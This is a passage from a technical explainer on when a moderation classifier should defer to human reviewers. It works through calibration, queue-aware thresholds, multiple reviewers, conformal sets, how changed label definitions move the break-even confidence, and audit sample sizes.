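"Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" had raw scores of 1.2 and −0.4. A defer score of 2.5 gives an estimated human accuracy of 12.2/(12.2 + 0.67) = 0.95. A defer score of 1.2, the same as the top label's score, gives 0.83, which is also the top label's probability. The formula leaves out the top label so that the two estimates are equal exactly when the two scores are equal. Picking the higher score therefore also picks the higher probability.

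Cao and colleagues compared the three losses. The simulated expert in the CIFAR-100 rows was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes. The other two data sets include information about real annotators. Coverage is again the share of cases the classifier decides.

| Data set | Loss | System error | Coverage | ECE of human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateSpeech | original softmax | 8.7% | 70% | 0.040 |
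| | one-vs-all | 9.6% | 77% | 0.017 |
| | asymmetric softmax | 8.1% | 82% | 0.015 |
| ImageNet-16H | original softmax | 15.1% | 26% | 0.229 |
| | one-vs-all | 14.2% | 22% | 0.116 |
| | asymmetric softmax | 12.6% | 39% | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 | original softmax | 24.1% | 60% | 0.187 |
| | one-vs-all | 22.8% | 80% | 0.061 |
| | asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 93% | 0.056 |

The 9.6% error reported for one-vs-all on hate speech may be a mistake. The system defers 23% of cases, so a 30% limit on deferrals shouldn't affect it, yet the error reported with that limit is 8.6%.

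Both remedies improve the estimates, and the asymmetric version also needs fewer reviews. At the messaging platform's prices, 10,000 of the hate-speech cases would cost about $19,700 with the asymmetric version and $23,300 with the original loss. On ImageNet-16H, a set of artificially distorted photographs, the best ECE is 0.081. An error of that size in a(x) amounts to $1.60 a message, nearly the price of a review. These estimates therefore need the same checks and corrections as the classifier's confidence.

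### How finely the deferral rule must be calibrated

An estimate of human accuracy can be calibrated and still be too coarse to show which cases reviewers should see. Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.83 on each of 900 messages. Reviewers are 98% accurate on 600 of them and 74% accurate on the other 300, which averages 90%. A model that estimates human accuracy as 0.90 for every message is therefore perfectly calibrated. Since 0.90 − 0.10 is less than 0.83, the system decides all 900 messages itself, at a cost of $3,060. Sending only the 600 to reviewers would reduce the cost to $2,460.

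Nalisnick and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, a calibrated deferral rule is optimal if and only if the groups over which it is calibrated separate the cases the person should decide from the cases the model should decide. The rule requires only an estimate of whether the reviewer's accuracy on each message is above or below the classifier's confidence, not the exact accuracy. The more specialised the reviewers' knowledge, the more often this changes from one message to the next. In the extreme, the system would need such detailed information about the reviewer's knowledge that it might not need the reviewer.

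They also found a reason to give the deferral model the classifier's output as an input. Without it, the deferral model has to learn for itself where the classifier is confident. Most implementations leave this input out, although Madras and colleagues included it from the start.

#### What only the reviewer can see

A person who has only the same information as the classifier can't beat the best possible classifier. Reviewers have a lasting advantage only if they have more information, such as the earlier conversation or the history between two users. But if the deferral model lacks that information too, it can't predict when the reviewer will benefit from it.

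Suppose 80% of messages like "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" follow a conversation that makes the meaning clear, and reviewers are right about 99% of those. The other 20% have no preceding conversation, and reviewers are right about 60% of them. A review costs an average of $2.20 with a conversation and $10 without one, or $3.76 across all the messages. An automatic decision costs $3.40, so a system given only the text should decide all of these messages automatically. If the system were also told which messages had a conversation, it could send those to reviewers and decide the rest automatically, for an average cost of $2.44 a message.

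No loss function or amount of training on the text alone can recover the missing $0.96. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a shortfall disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is the better judge of a given input. In this example the remedy is simple, because the deferral model only needs a flag for whether there is a conversation and doesn't have to understand it.

### When the queue is full

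A full queue raises the effective price of a review, as the section on costs showed. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how the threshold should follow the backlog. They proved that the best policy is still a threshold on the classifier's accuracy, but one that moves:

threshold = 1 − M/(cost of an error),

where M is the price of a review plus the expected future cost of making the queue one message longer.

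Suppose each minute a message waits costs $0.01, reviewers finish one message every two minutes on average, and 99 are already waiting. A new message will take about 200 minutes, which adds $2 to the $2 cost of review. M is therefore $4, and the threshold is 0.80 instead of 0.90. If more messages will arrive after the new one, M is higher still, because the new message delays them.

Their system also has to learn how accurate the classifier is at each confidence level, and it gets labels only for the messages it defers. If the classifier is right 80% of the time at some level, there is a 51% chance that the first three reviewed predictions are all correct. A system that relied on the observed accuracy of 100% would then stop deferring messages at that level, so it would get no more labels to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower bound on the accuracy.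 In a run of 50,000 rounds, the bound reaches 0.90 only after about 125 correct predictions in a row.

They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions. Taking the queue into account was essential when experts were slow, but made no difference when experts finished each question before the next arrived. They assume that experts are always right and that the classifier's accuracy at each level doesn't change. If reviewers make mistakes, a platform would have to add their expected errors to M.

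### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the optimal rule compares the classifier with the best reviewer for the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to this setting and shows that the softmax fault now spreads from one reviewer's estimate to another's. The estimated probability that a reviewer is right is that reviewer's output divided by 1 minus the sum of all reviewers' outputs. Take two reviewers who are right 95% and 90% of the time. Their ideal outputs are 0.333 and 0.316, which leaves 0.351. If the network sets the first output 0.05 too high, the remainder shrinks to 0.301, and the estimate for the second reviewer rises from 0.90 to 1.05 even though that reviewer's own output is correct.

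Adding reviewers causes more problems in training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original softmax loss gives a message more weight for every reviewer who gets it right. If six of eight are right, the message counts seven times as much as in ordinary training, so the network concentrates on easy messages. One proposed repair credits only one correct reviewer per message and pushes down the scores of the others. In a simulation, that version never chose a rare specialist where it should have. On a real platform, that specialist could be the only moderator who reads a particular language.

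Asymmetric softmax also deteriorates as experts are added. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who mostly duplicated each other, its classifier's accuracy fell from 83% with 8 experts to 68% with 32. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by using an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, with no shared scores. Their classifier's accuracy stayed at about 91% and the whole system's at about 92%. On records of forest cover, the system was right 93.4% of the time and its classifier 94.1%. If the classifier's figure covers all cases, deferring slightly reduced accuracy.

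This design is close to the simple method that Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve. It models the labels and each reviewer's accuracy separately, then compares the estimates. The experiments suggest that keeping the two estimates separate helps more than training them to compete.

All these methods need records of each reviewer's decisions, but moderators leave and new ones join. Montreuil and colleagues leave the problem of changing reviewers to later work, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses it. Madras and colleagues suggest a simpler approach: pooling decisions from many people, since their mistakes tend to follow common patterns. On a platform with high turnover, a model of the average moderator is probably the only kind that would stay useful.

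#### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction is another way to decide whether the classifier or a person should label a message. It gives each message a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The developers take labelled messages that they didn't use for training, look up the probability the classifier gave to each correct label, and find the cut-off that 95% of these probabilities exceed. For a new message, the set includes every label whose probability is above the cut-off. If the set has only one label, the system uses it, but if it has two, a person decides.

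On the simulated day, the cut-off is about 0.14, so a message goes to a person when its top-label confidence is below 0.86. With two labels, conformal deferral is thus an ordinary review threshold set from a target probability instead of prices. The guarantee holds if new messages resemble the labelled ones, but it covers all traffic, including the deferred messages, whose sets always contain the true label. All 500 misses are among the roughly 6,700 messages the system decides, so its selective risk is 7.5%, not 5%.

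Verma and colleagues use conformal inference to choose reviewers instead of labels. When the system defers, the method picks a small group of reviewers to ask, and the group's size varies by case. They recommend this where asking another person costs almost nothing. At $2 a review, it is rarely worth the money. If three reviewers each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. When a mistake costs $20, using three reviewers instead of one saves $1.92 in errors but adds $4 in reviews. For a credible threat, where a mistake costs $200, the same two extra reviews would save $19.20.

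### When data on human decisions are worth collecting

Every platform with human reviewers needs an estimate of e on its deferred messages, because wrongly assuming that reviewers are perfect can add more loss than the classifier removes. Whether a single estimate is enough depends on how much e varies between messages the platform can tell apart.

Suppose the simulated day consists of two equally large groups with the same distribution of confidences, and reviewers err on 2% of the first and 15% of the second. The best single threshold is 0.815, and the day costs about $21,400. Using a threshold of 0.88 for the first group and 0.75 for the second saves about $1,100 a day, reducing the cost to about $20,300. Having a panel of three check 400 deferred messages from each group would cost $4,800, which the platform would recover within a week. If the error rates were 4% and 6%, separate thresholds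 would save less than $50 a day, and a single threshold of 0.85 would be good enough.

A sensible platform would therefore first split its checked messages by language, topic and predicted label, then set a separate threshold wherever the reviewers' error rate clearly differs. Training a model to predict human accuracy becomes worthwhile when there are too many groups to handle by hand, or when the system has to choose between moderators with different specialities. The platform should train this model separately from the classifier, with the classifier's confidence as one of the inputs, so that the review cost can change or the classifier can be replaced without starting again.

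The evidence for going further is weak. Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated, and their strengths followed simple patterns that a network can learn easily. Records of human decisions also become outdated, because moderators leave, gain experience or begin to apply a new rule before the classifier has learned it.

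## What a changed label definition does to the threshold

When a platform rewrites its harassment rule, the messages, the classifier and the losses stay the same, but some decisions that were right under the old rule become wrong. Suppose the platform extends the rule to mockery of someone's appearance. A user writes "Did you lose a bet with your hairdresser?", and the classifier, which learned the old rule, still gives this message a 0.04 probability of harassment. Its 0.96 confidence in "not harassment" was reasonable under the old rule, but that label is almost certainly wrong under the new one.

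### Three changes that go by the name "label drift"

In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. During a school holiday, for example, harassment might rise from 12% to 15% of messages while harassing messages look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harassment then rise by the same factor for every message, here (0.15/0.85) / (0.12/0.88) = 1.29.

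Annotators can also gradually change how they apply a rule whose wording stays the same. Moderators who have read thousands of insults may stop flagging the mild ones. The correct label under the written rule stays the same, but P(m | x), the probability that a moderator gives message x the label m, changes. If the platform judges labels by the written rule, the moderators' error rate has risen. If it treats their decisions as the truth, the drift is in effect an unannounced change to the rule.

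When somebody rewrites the label definition, the messages stay the same, but P(y | x) changes for those that the new wording covers. For the hairdresser joke it rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while for "See you at practice tonight" it doesn't change.

| | Mix of messages | Class frequencies | Correct label for a given message | Label that moderators record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | changes | change | odds change by one factor for all | changes with the correct label |
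| Annotators slide | same | same | same | changes |
| Rule rewritten | same | usually change | changes where the new wording applies | changes once moderators adopt the rule |

In *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) use "label drift" to mean a change in class frequencies, and mention annotation criteria separately as one source of mismatch between data sets. A method advertised as handling label drift may therefore do nothing about a change in how the labels are defined.

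The class-frequency correction from the section on confidence can't account for a changed label definition, because it multiplies every message's odds by the same factor. Suppose the new rule turns 300 of the day's 8,800 harmless messages into harassment, so the share of harassment again rises from 12% to 15%. The factor is then 1.29. The correction raises the hairdresser joke only from 0.04 to 0.05, though its score should now be close to 1. It also raises an ordinary insult from 0.88 to just over 0.90, so the system now removes the message automatically, although the rule on insults hasn't changed. If the platform also stops counting 300 rude exchanges between friends as harassment, the share stays at 12%. The factor is then 1, so the correction changes nothing, even though the correct label has changed for 600 messages.

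Correcting probabilities for the new share of positive labels also fails when annotators' standards drift. If moderators start skipping mild insults, the recorded share of harassment might fall from 12% to 10%, and the correction lowers the probability for every message. A threat with a probability of 0.91 drops to 0.89 and goes to review, even though moderators still flag threats as strictly as before.

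### The new break-even confidence

A short derivation gives the threshold under the new rule. Take only the messages for which the classifier predicts one label, say "not harassment", and let p be its confidence. Assume that p was calibrated for this predicted class under the old rule, so that a share p of the decisions were right. The new rule makes a share a of the right decisions wrong and a share b of the wrong decisions right. The accuracy of messages with old confidence p becomes

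p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

An automatic decision is still worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 1 − c. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the new break-even confidence:

p = (1 − c − b) / (1 − a − b).

(This requires a + b to be less than 1. Beyond that, the new rule reverses so many labels that higher confidence means lower accuracy.)

If the platform only widens its rule, harmless messages can become harassment, but harassment can't become harmless. For "not harassment" predictions, a is therefore positive and b is 0. For "harassment" predictions, a is 0 and b is positive, because some removals that used to be mistakes are now correct. The two predicted labels therefore need different thresholds after the change, even if they shared one before.

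| a (right decisions that become wrong) | b (wrong decisions that become right) | Break-even confidence at c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.054 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.12 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.054 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

At a = 0.054, the new rule makes only about one in 19 right decisions wrong, but the threshold moves from 0.90 to 0.95, halfway to 1. At a = 0.12, no confidence is high enough to skip review. Predictions with an old confidence of 1 are now right 88% of the time (1 − a), and those with lower confidence are right less often, so the platform should review every "not harassment" prediction. The limit above which no confidence is high enough is a = c. A positive b doesn't change this limit, because at a confidence of 1 there are no wrong decisions that could become right.

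The less a review costs relative to an error, the less change in the label definition the system can tolerate. For credible threats, a miss costs $200 and a review costs $2, so c, the ratio of review cost to error cost, is 0.01. If a new rule makes more than 1% of previously correct decisions wrong, every automatic decision has a higher expected cost than a review.

On the simulated day from the earlier sections, the classifier predicts "not harassment" for half of the 10,000 messages. At the old threshold of 0.90, handling these messages costs about $7,900. If the new rule makes 5.4% of the correct predictions among them wrong and the platform keeps the old threshold, errors almost double and the cost rises to about $10,400, more than the $10,000 it would cost to review all 5,000. Raising the threshold for these messages to 0.95 lowers the cost to about $9,700, which recovers about $700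 of the $2,500 increase. The remaining $1,800 or so comes from using a classifier that still predicts labels under the old rule.

These figures assume that reviewers apply the new rule perfectly from the first day. If they get a share e of cases wrong, the numerator becomes 1 − c − e − b. With e = 0.05 and the same a, the break-even confidence is 0.85/0.946, or about 0.90, the same as before the change. The old threshold would then be right only by coincidence, because the classifier and the reviewers would both be less accurate and the two effects would offset each other.

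### Which messages the new rule touches

The formula assumes that a and b do not vary with confidence. Real rule changes rarely affect all confidence levels equally, and the right response depends on the confidence scores of the affected messages. The table shows the accuracy of "not harassment" predictions after three invented changes, all with b = 0. In the first, a is 0.054 at every confidence. In the second, a is 0.10 at a confidence of 0.90 and falls steadily to 0 at 0.95. In the third, a is 0.15 among messages scored 0.99 and 0 elsewhere.

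| Old confidence | Changes spread evenly | Changes on borderline messages | Changes on messages the model was sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 87% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 99% | 84% |
| Best policy | threshold of 0.95 | threshold of 0.93 | review the messages at 0.99 and decide the others |

Label changes do the least damage when they affect borderline messages. If the classifier's old confidence was below 0.90 on every message whose label changed, the threshold wouldn't need to move, because people already read those messages and can apply the new rule. Some diagnostic definitions probably work this way. If a medical body lowers the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, only patients between the old and new levels get a different diagnosis, and a classifier trained on the old definition should already be unsure about many of them. But a classifier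 that sees the blood-sugar reading itself can be certain about a patient just below the old level.

The third column, which includes the hairdresser joke, is the dangerous one. The old rule clearly allowed mockery of someone's appearance, so the classifier learned to label such messages harmless with high confidence. After the change, deciding a message automatically costs $3.17 on average at a score of 0.99 and $1.60 at 0.92. No threshold can send the first message to review and still decide the second automatically. Raising the threshold makes things worse, because it sends the safe messages to people while the classifier keeps deciding the ones the new rule covers. In Doku's terms, the change has created an inversion zone. The platform has to retrain the classifier or identify the affected messages another way, perhaps by topic.

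New prohibitions are likely to produce this pattern whenever they cover content that was plainly acceptable before. Clarifying a vague clause should mostly affect borderline messages. A platform can't tell these two kinds of change apart by the length of the amendment, because changing one word in a list of protected groups can reverse the label of messages that were easy for the classifier.

### How a pooled check misses the change

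Suppose 1,000 messages fall in a narrow confidence band, and the classifier predicts "not harassment" for 500 of them and "harassment" for the other 500. Under the old definition of harassment, about 93% of the predictions in each group were correct. The platform then widens the definition to cover content that the classifier had often flagged by mistake.

| | Accuracy, old rule | Accuracy, new rule | Errors, old rule | Errors, new rule | Cost per automatic decision, new rule |
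|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not harassment" | 93% | 88% | 35 | 60 | $2.40 |
| "Harassment" | 93% | 98% | 35 | 10 | $0.40 |
| Both | 93% | 93% | 70 | 70 | $1.40 |

The pooled accuracy and the number of errors don't change, so someone who compares average confidence with accuracy in this band would find 93% before and after. But each automatic "not harassment" now costs $2.40, and a review costs $2. Sending those 500 messages to people and continuing to remove the others automatically would cost $1,200, compared with $1,400 for deciding them all automatically.

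In the first row, a = 0.05/0.93 = 0.054, which gives the threshold of 0.95 in the previous derivation. In the second row, b = 0.05/0.07 = 0.71. If that share held at every confidence, the break-even point for "harassment" predictions would fall to 0.65. The definition change would then replace the single threshold of 0.90 with two, 0.95 and 0.65.

The cancellation is exact only because the two groups are the same size. With 750 "not harassment" and 250 "harassment" predictions, the pooled accuracy would fall from 93% to 90.5%. A large enough sample would show the drop, but a platform could conclude that it had nothing to fix, because 90.5% is still above the 90% that the threshold requires. In either case, checking each predicted class separately, as top-label calibration requires, reveals the 88% accuracy, but only with labels made under the new rule. On a test set labeled before the change,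 both groups would still score 93%.

The class-frequency correction is too weak here as well. In this band, the share of harassment rises from 50% to 55%, which multiplies the odds of harassment by 1.22. The corrected confidence for "not harassment" would be about 0.92, and the system would keep deciding messages on which it is right 88% of the time.

An average can also hide errors when there is no new rule. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5's labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. Deeper replies address people more often, so toxicity appears to rise by 0.93 percentage points per level of thread depth under Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points under the raters' labels. Yue also proved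 that overall agreement barely constrains such a trend. Labels with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.9 could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

The study concerns a labeller's bias, but for a platform that changes its source of labels, the effect is much the same as revising the definition. Google's Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments, ends service at the end of 2026, and language models will probably take over much of its work. Suppose a platform treated Haiku's verdicts as the correct labels without changing its policy. If its classifier's right "non-toxic" decisions were typical of all non-toxic comments, a would be 0.12 for comments without "you" and 0.51 for those with four or more. Both are above c = 0.10, so no automatic "non-toxic" decision would be worthwhile when measured against the new labels.

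### Criteria that shift while people grade

People who apply rules also change their understanding of them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a study of nine practitioners who build products on language models. The researchers gave them 100 outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each one. Participants had up to 40 minutes to write criteria for a good output, mark individual outputs as good or bad, and use a tool called EvalGen to turn the criteria into automatic checks.

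Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading, so their criteria change as they grade. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

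The move from "all" to "most" narrows the definition of a bad output. A classifier trained on the early grades would now reject outputs that the graders accept, while some of the outputs it wrongly passed would become correct passes. In the terms used above, its "bad" predictions would have a positive a and its "good" predictions a positive b. We can't estimate either value from the study, because it involved no classifier with a threshold and didn't count how many grades the changes would reverse. The participants were also inventing criteria for an unfamiliar task in under an hour, whereas moderators apply a written policy for months. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time wouldn't settle the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, but they didn't test this.

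Consistency can be a misleading measure of stability, because graders may keep their grades consistent after changing their minds. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, not because it seemed bad.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), found the same drift with other people and tasks. Experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, and again after seeing the model's output. Their criteria changed between the two stages and became more alike across groups, because in the second stage everyone based them on features of the output. This suggests that a moderation policy drafted before anyone has applied it to real messages will probably change soon after launch.

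### Ratings that change between two occasions

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured stability more directly in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six were AI-generated. The seventh was written by people and was the same both times, though the participants didn't know it would be repeated.

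On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time. This is weak evidence for the drift in the paper's title, because the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is clearer. The intraclass correlation between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.586, where 1 means identical scores, and a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to show a real change of opinion rather than noise. The relative weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

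Zhang and colleagues also fitted a language model's scoring to the first round of ratings and used it to choose AI-generated ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change in rating for the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, and they concluded that tuning to one round of ratings gives only a temporary improvement. But this correction relies on a single noisy rating from each person on each occasion. The interval for the corrected result, −0.77 to 0.45, includes gains larger than the original 0.29, so the gain may have been real but the study too small to confirm it.

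Inconsistency and drift require different responses when setting a review threshold. Suppose moderators mislabel 5% of messages at random, while the rule and the correct labels stay the same. The measured accuracy then follows the formula with a = b = 0.05, so a classifier that is right 93% of the time appears to be right 88.7% of the time. That is almost the same drop as in the widened-harassment example. A platform that mistook it for a definition change would raise its threshold to 0.944 and send messages to review unnecessarily. The platform can distinguish the two by checking the measured accuracy of both predicted labels. Random errors lower both, whereas a wider definition lowers one and raises the other.

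Slips can be much more common than 5%. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart, in four language tasks. The workers repeated their first answer 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time when judging whether a text was offensive. The researchers had picked 50 items per task on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer reversals, but a review queue consists largely of difficult messages.

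Abercrombie and colleagues also propose comparing annotators' agreement with one another to their agreement with their own earlier labels. If both are low, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. If annotators agree with one another but not with their earlier labels, they may have changed their minds together. The researchers expect this to be rare, and mention shifts in public values after events such as #MeToo as a possible cause. A team of moderators that gradually became more lenient would produce the same pattern. The comparison is only a guide, since the experiments did not confirm that it can separate ambiguous items from matters of opinion.

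### Rule changes at real organisations

A policy change can require a content platform to retrain several classifiers. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives the example of an advertisement for solar panels, which a new policy on political advertising might classify differently. Until the classifiers are retrained, the platform has to apply the policy late, accept mistakes or rely heavily on human reviewers. The platform can use *a* in the break-even formula to judge whether a higher threshold is enough or whether people have to read everything with the affected label.

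Pinterest measures the effect of a guideline change before applying it to any system. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), its policy experts relabel an existing reference set under the new guidelines, and staff chart how many items move from each old label to each new one. This comes close to measuring a and b, but a platform would also have to split the items by the classifier's prediction, because a is a share of the classifier's right decisions, not of all items. It should also expect some labels to change merely because people read the items again. If experts would reverse 5% of their labels under the old rule, a flow of 8% is weak evidence of the new rule's effect.

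Statistical offices face the same problem when they revise the codes for jobs and industries. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a thorough revision of the international, European and Spanish codes for economic activities, and CodIA, a tool that helps find the right 2025 Spanish code from a description of a business. Suppose a revision splits one code into two, with 80% of businesses going to the first and 20% to the second. An office that keeps its old classifier and translates the old code into the larger new one has a = 0.20 for that code. At c = 0.10, it shouldn't code any of these businesses automatically, however confident the classifier is. If a revision merges two codes, confusing them is no longer an error, so a is 0, b is positive and the threshold can fall.

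*Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (2024), which presents a model for assigning standard codes to occupations, recommends checking a small sample around the intended confidence cut-off and sending everything below it to a person. The paper warns that when users need a different target classification, a cut-off can help but doesn't change what the model has learned. Changing that requires further training, for which a modest number of new labels can be enough.

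None of these works isolates how a revised definition changed the right threshold for a deployed classifier. They describe how organisations notice, measure or absorb the change, but don't report accuracy at each confidence level before and after it. The values of a and b in this section are therefore illustrative. The formula is algebra, so it holds for any values, but a platform can't look up the size of a typical policy revision and has to measure its own.

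### Classifiers that read the policy

A language model that has the harassment rule in its prompt can apply a new rule as soon as somebody edits the text, with no delay for retraining. But the derivation assumes that each message's confidence stays the same while the correct label changes, which holds for an ordinary classifier. With a prompted model, new wording can change the predicted label, the confidence and the correct answer together, so the old confidence no longer predicts the new accuracy.

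After the edit, the model could handle the hairdresser joke in three ways. It might apply the new clause and label the joke "harassment" with high confidence, which is the reason to use such a model. Its confidence might drop to 0.60, in which case a person decides. Or it might fail to apply the clause and still report 0.96 for "not harassment". The formula describes only the last case.

New wording can also affect messages that have nothing to do with the change. Suppose the longer rule adds 1 to the log-odds of harassment for every message. "See you at practice tonight" moves from −3.18 to −2.18, so the model's confidence drops from 0.96 to just under 0.90 and the message goes to review. "Nobody would miss you if you stopped posting" moves from 1.6 to 2.6, which raises the confidence from 0.83 to 0.93, and the system now removes it without anyone reading it. Yet the new rule treats both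 messages the same way as the old one did. Such a shift is plausible, because Hu could reverse the direction of some models' errors by swapping the letters of the answer options. Any temperature or offset that developers fitted under the old prompt is out of date, because both the scores and the rule have changed.

The evidence on how models respond to policy text is mixed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, increasingly detailed versions of a moderation policy for posts on the social network Bluesky. Most decisions to flag a post stayed the same, and most changes were between neighbouring labels, such as different kinds of adult content. The paper interprets this as a sign that models respond sensibly to detail. However, most labels should stay the same when a policy describes the same rule in more detail, and they would also stay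 the same if a model paid little attention to the text. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the rule changed in a way that reversed the label of a common kind of message. Even when a label stays the same, the model's confidence in it can fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which would send the case to a human if the threshold lies between those values.

*CoPE* (2025) tackles inattention to the policy through training. Its developers wrote about 15 to 25 variations of each policy in some subject areas, for example by removing one group from the list that a hate speech rule protects, and relabelled the same content under every variation. Identical posts therefore carry contradictory labels, which the model can get right only by reading the accompanying policy. This addresses small policy edits with large consequences, which would leave an ordinary classifier confidently wrong. However, contradictory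 labels train the model to follow the text more directly than they train the separate skill of recognizing when it has misread the text.

*Case as Judge* (2026) leaves the model and its prompt unchanged and puts the policy into a library of past cases, which staff update when the rule changes. Its policy changes go beyond the two-class example here to include new labels, as well as moved boundaries and different outcomes for the same content. A new label complicates any threshold. If the platform splits "harassment" into "mockery" and "threats", the top-label confidence for a message that is certainly one of the two can fall from nearly 1 to 0.50. As with the mild and severe grades in the section on costs, a review is then worthwhile only if confusing the two labels is a serious error.

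## Detecting a definition change and resetting the threshold

A platform that rewrites its harassment rule knows the date of the change, but not how many of its automatic decisions the new rule has made wrong. If moderators gradually start to interpret the same rule differently, the platform doesn't know when the definition changed either.

### Why monitoring without labels misses the change

Ordinary monitoring can miss a definition change because it tracks a classifier's inputs and outputs, such as the vocabulary of messages and the share in each confidence band. After the platform bans mockery of someone's appearance, users still write "Did you lose a bet with your hairdresser?" as often as before, and the classifier is still 96% confident that the message is harmless, so the tracked numbers don't change.

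A more sophisticated monitor wouldn't help, because without new labels it has only the messages x and quantities computed from them, including the confidences. If the distribution of messages, P(x), stays the same, so does the distribution of everything computed from x. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks will therefore still raise an alarm in 5% of weeks after the definition changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains. When only P(y | x) changed, every label-free measure stayed exactly the same. A monitor can detect the change only indirectly, if users react to the new rule by writing differently.

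*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) points out that such monitors also raise alarms at harmless changes in the traffic. It also surveys the alternative of tracking the classifier's error rate, which requires correct labels soon after each decision.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, tried to avoid both problems. Their monitor counts the cases about which the classifier is uncertain, and they argue that this tracks changes in P(y | x) without labels. This can work when the inputs change along with the labels, as when spammers disguise their messages, but the count stays the same when only the labeling rule changes.

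Sethi and Kantardzic avoid labels because of their cost. At two cents a tweet, labelling 0.5% of 500 million daily tweets would take $50,000 and 350 workers a day. But the number of labels a platform needs depends on how large a fall in accuracy it wants to detect, not on a fixed share of its traffic. The calculation below gives about 190 labels, which would cost less than $4 at the same price.

### What the review queue leaves out

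The review queue provides labels only for messages below the threshold. The 4,853 messages that the system decides on the simulated day get no labels, so the queue can't show how many of those decisions are right.

The queue may still help detect a change. If moderators suddenly start overturning more "not harassment" predictions, the rule or their reading of it has probably changed. But they never see the messages the classifier was sure of, such as the hairdresser joke, so the queue can't reveal a change that affects only those messages.

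User reports have a similar gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content. This share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report the violating content they see, and some people seek it out.

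### Drawing an audit sample

The remedy is an audit sample, a random selection of automatically decided cases that humans label. Because a widened rule can make one predicted label less accurate and the other more accurate, the platform should sample each predicted label separately. It should also split each label's cases by confidence, say into 0.90–0.95 and above 0.95, which gives four groups.

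#### How many labels it takes

Suppose the classifier was right on 93% of a group's messages under the old rule, and the platform wants to notice a fall to 88%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The standard formula for the number of labels is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The constants come from the normal distribution, which exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time and stays below 0.842 standard deviations 80% of the time. Here the formula gives

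n = [(1.645 × 0.255 + 0.842 × 0.325) / 0.05]² = 13.87² ≈ 192,

or 193 to be safe. The platform would raise an alarm at 20 or more errors among the 193. That happens about 5% of the time if accuracy is still 93%, and about 79% of the time if it has fallen to 88%.

| Fall in accuracy | Labels for each group | Cost at $2 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 93% to 91% | 1,091 | $2,182 |
| 93% to 88% | 193 | $386 |
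| 93% to 85% | 82 | $164 |
| 93% to 80% | 34 | $68 |

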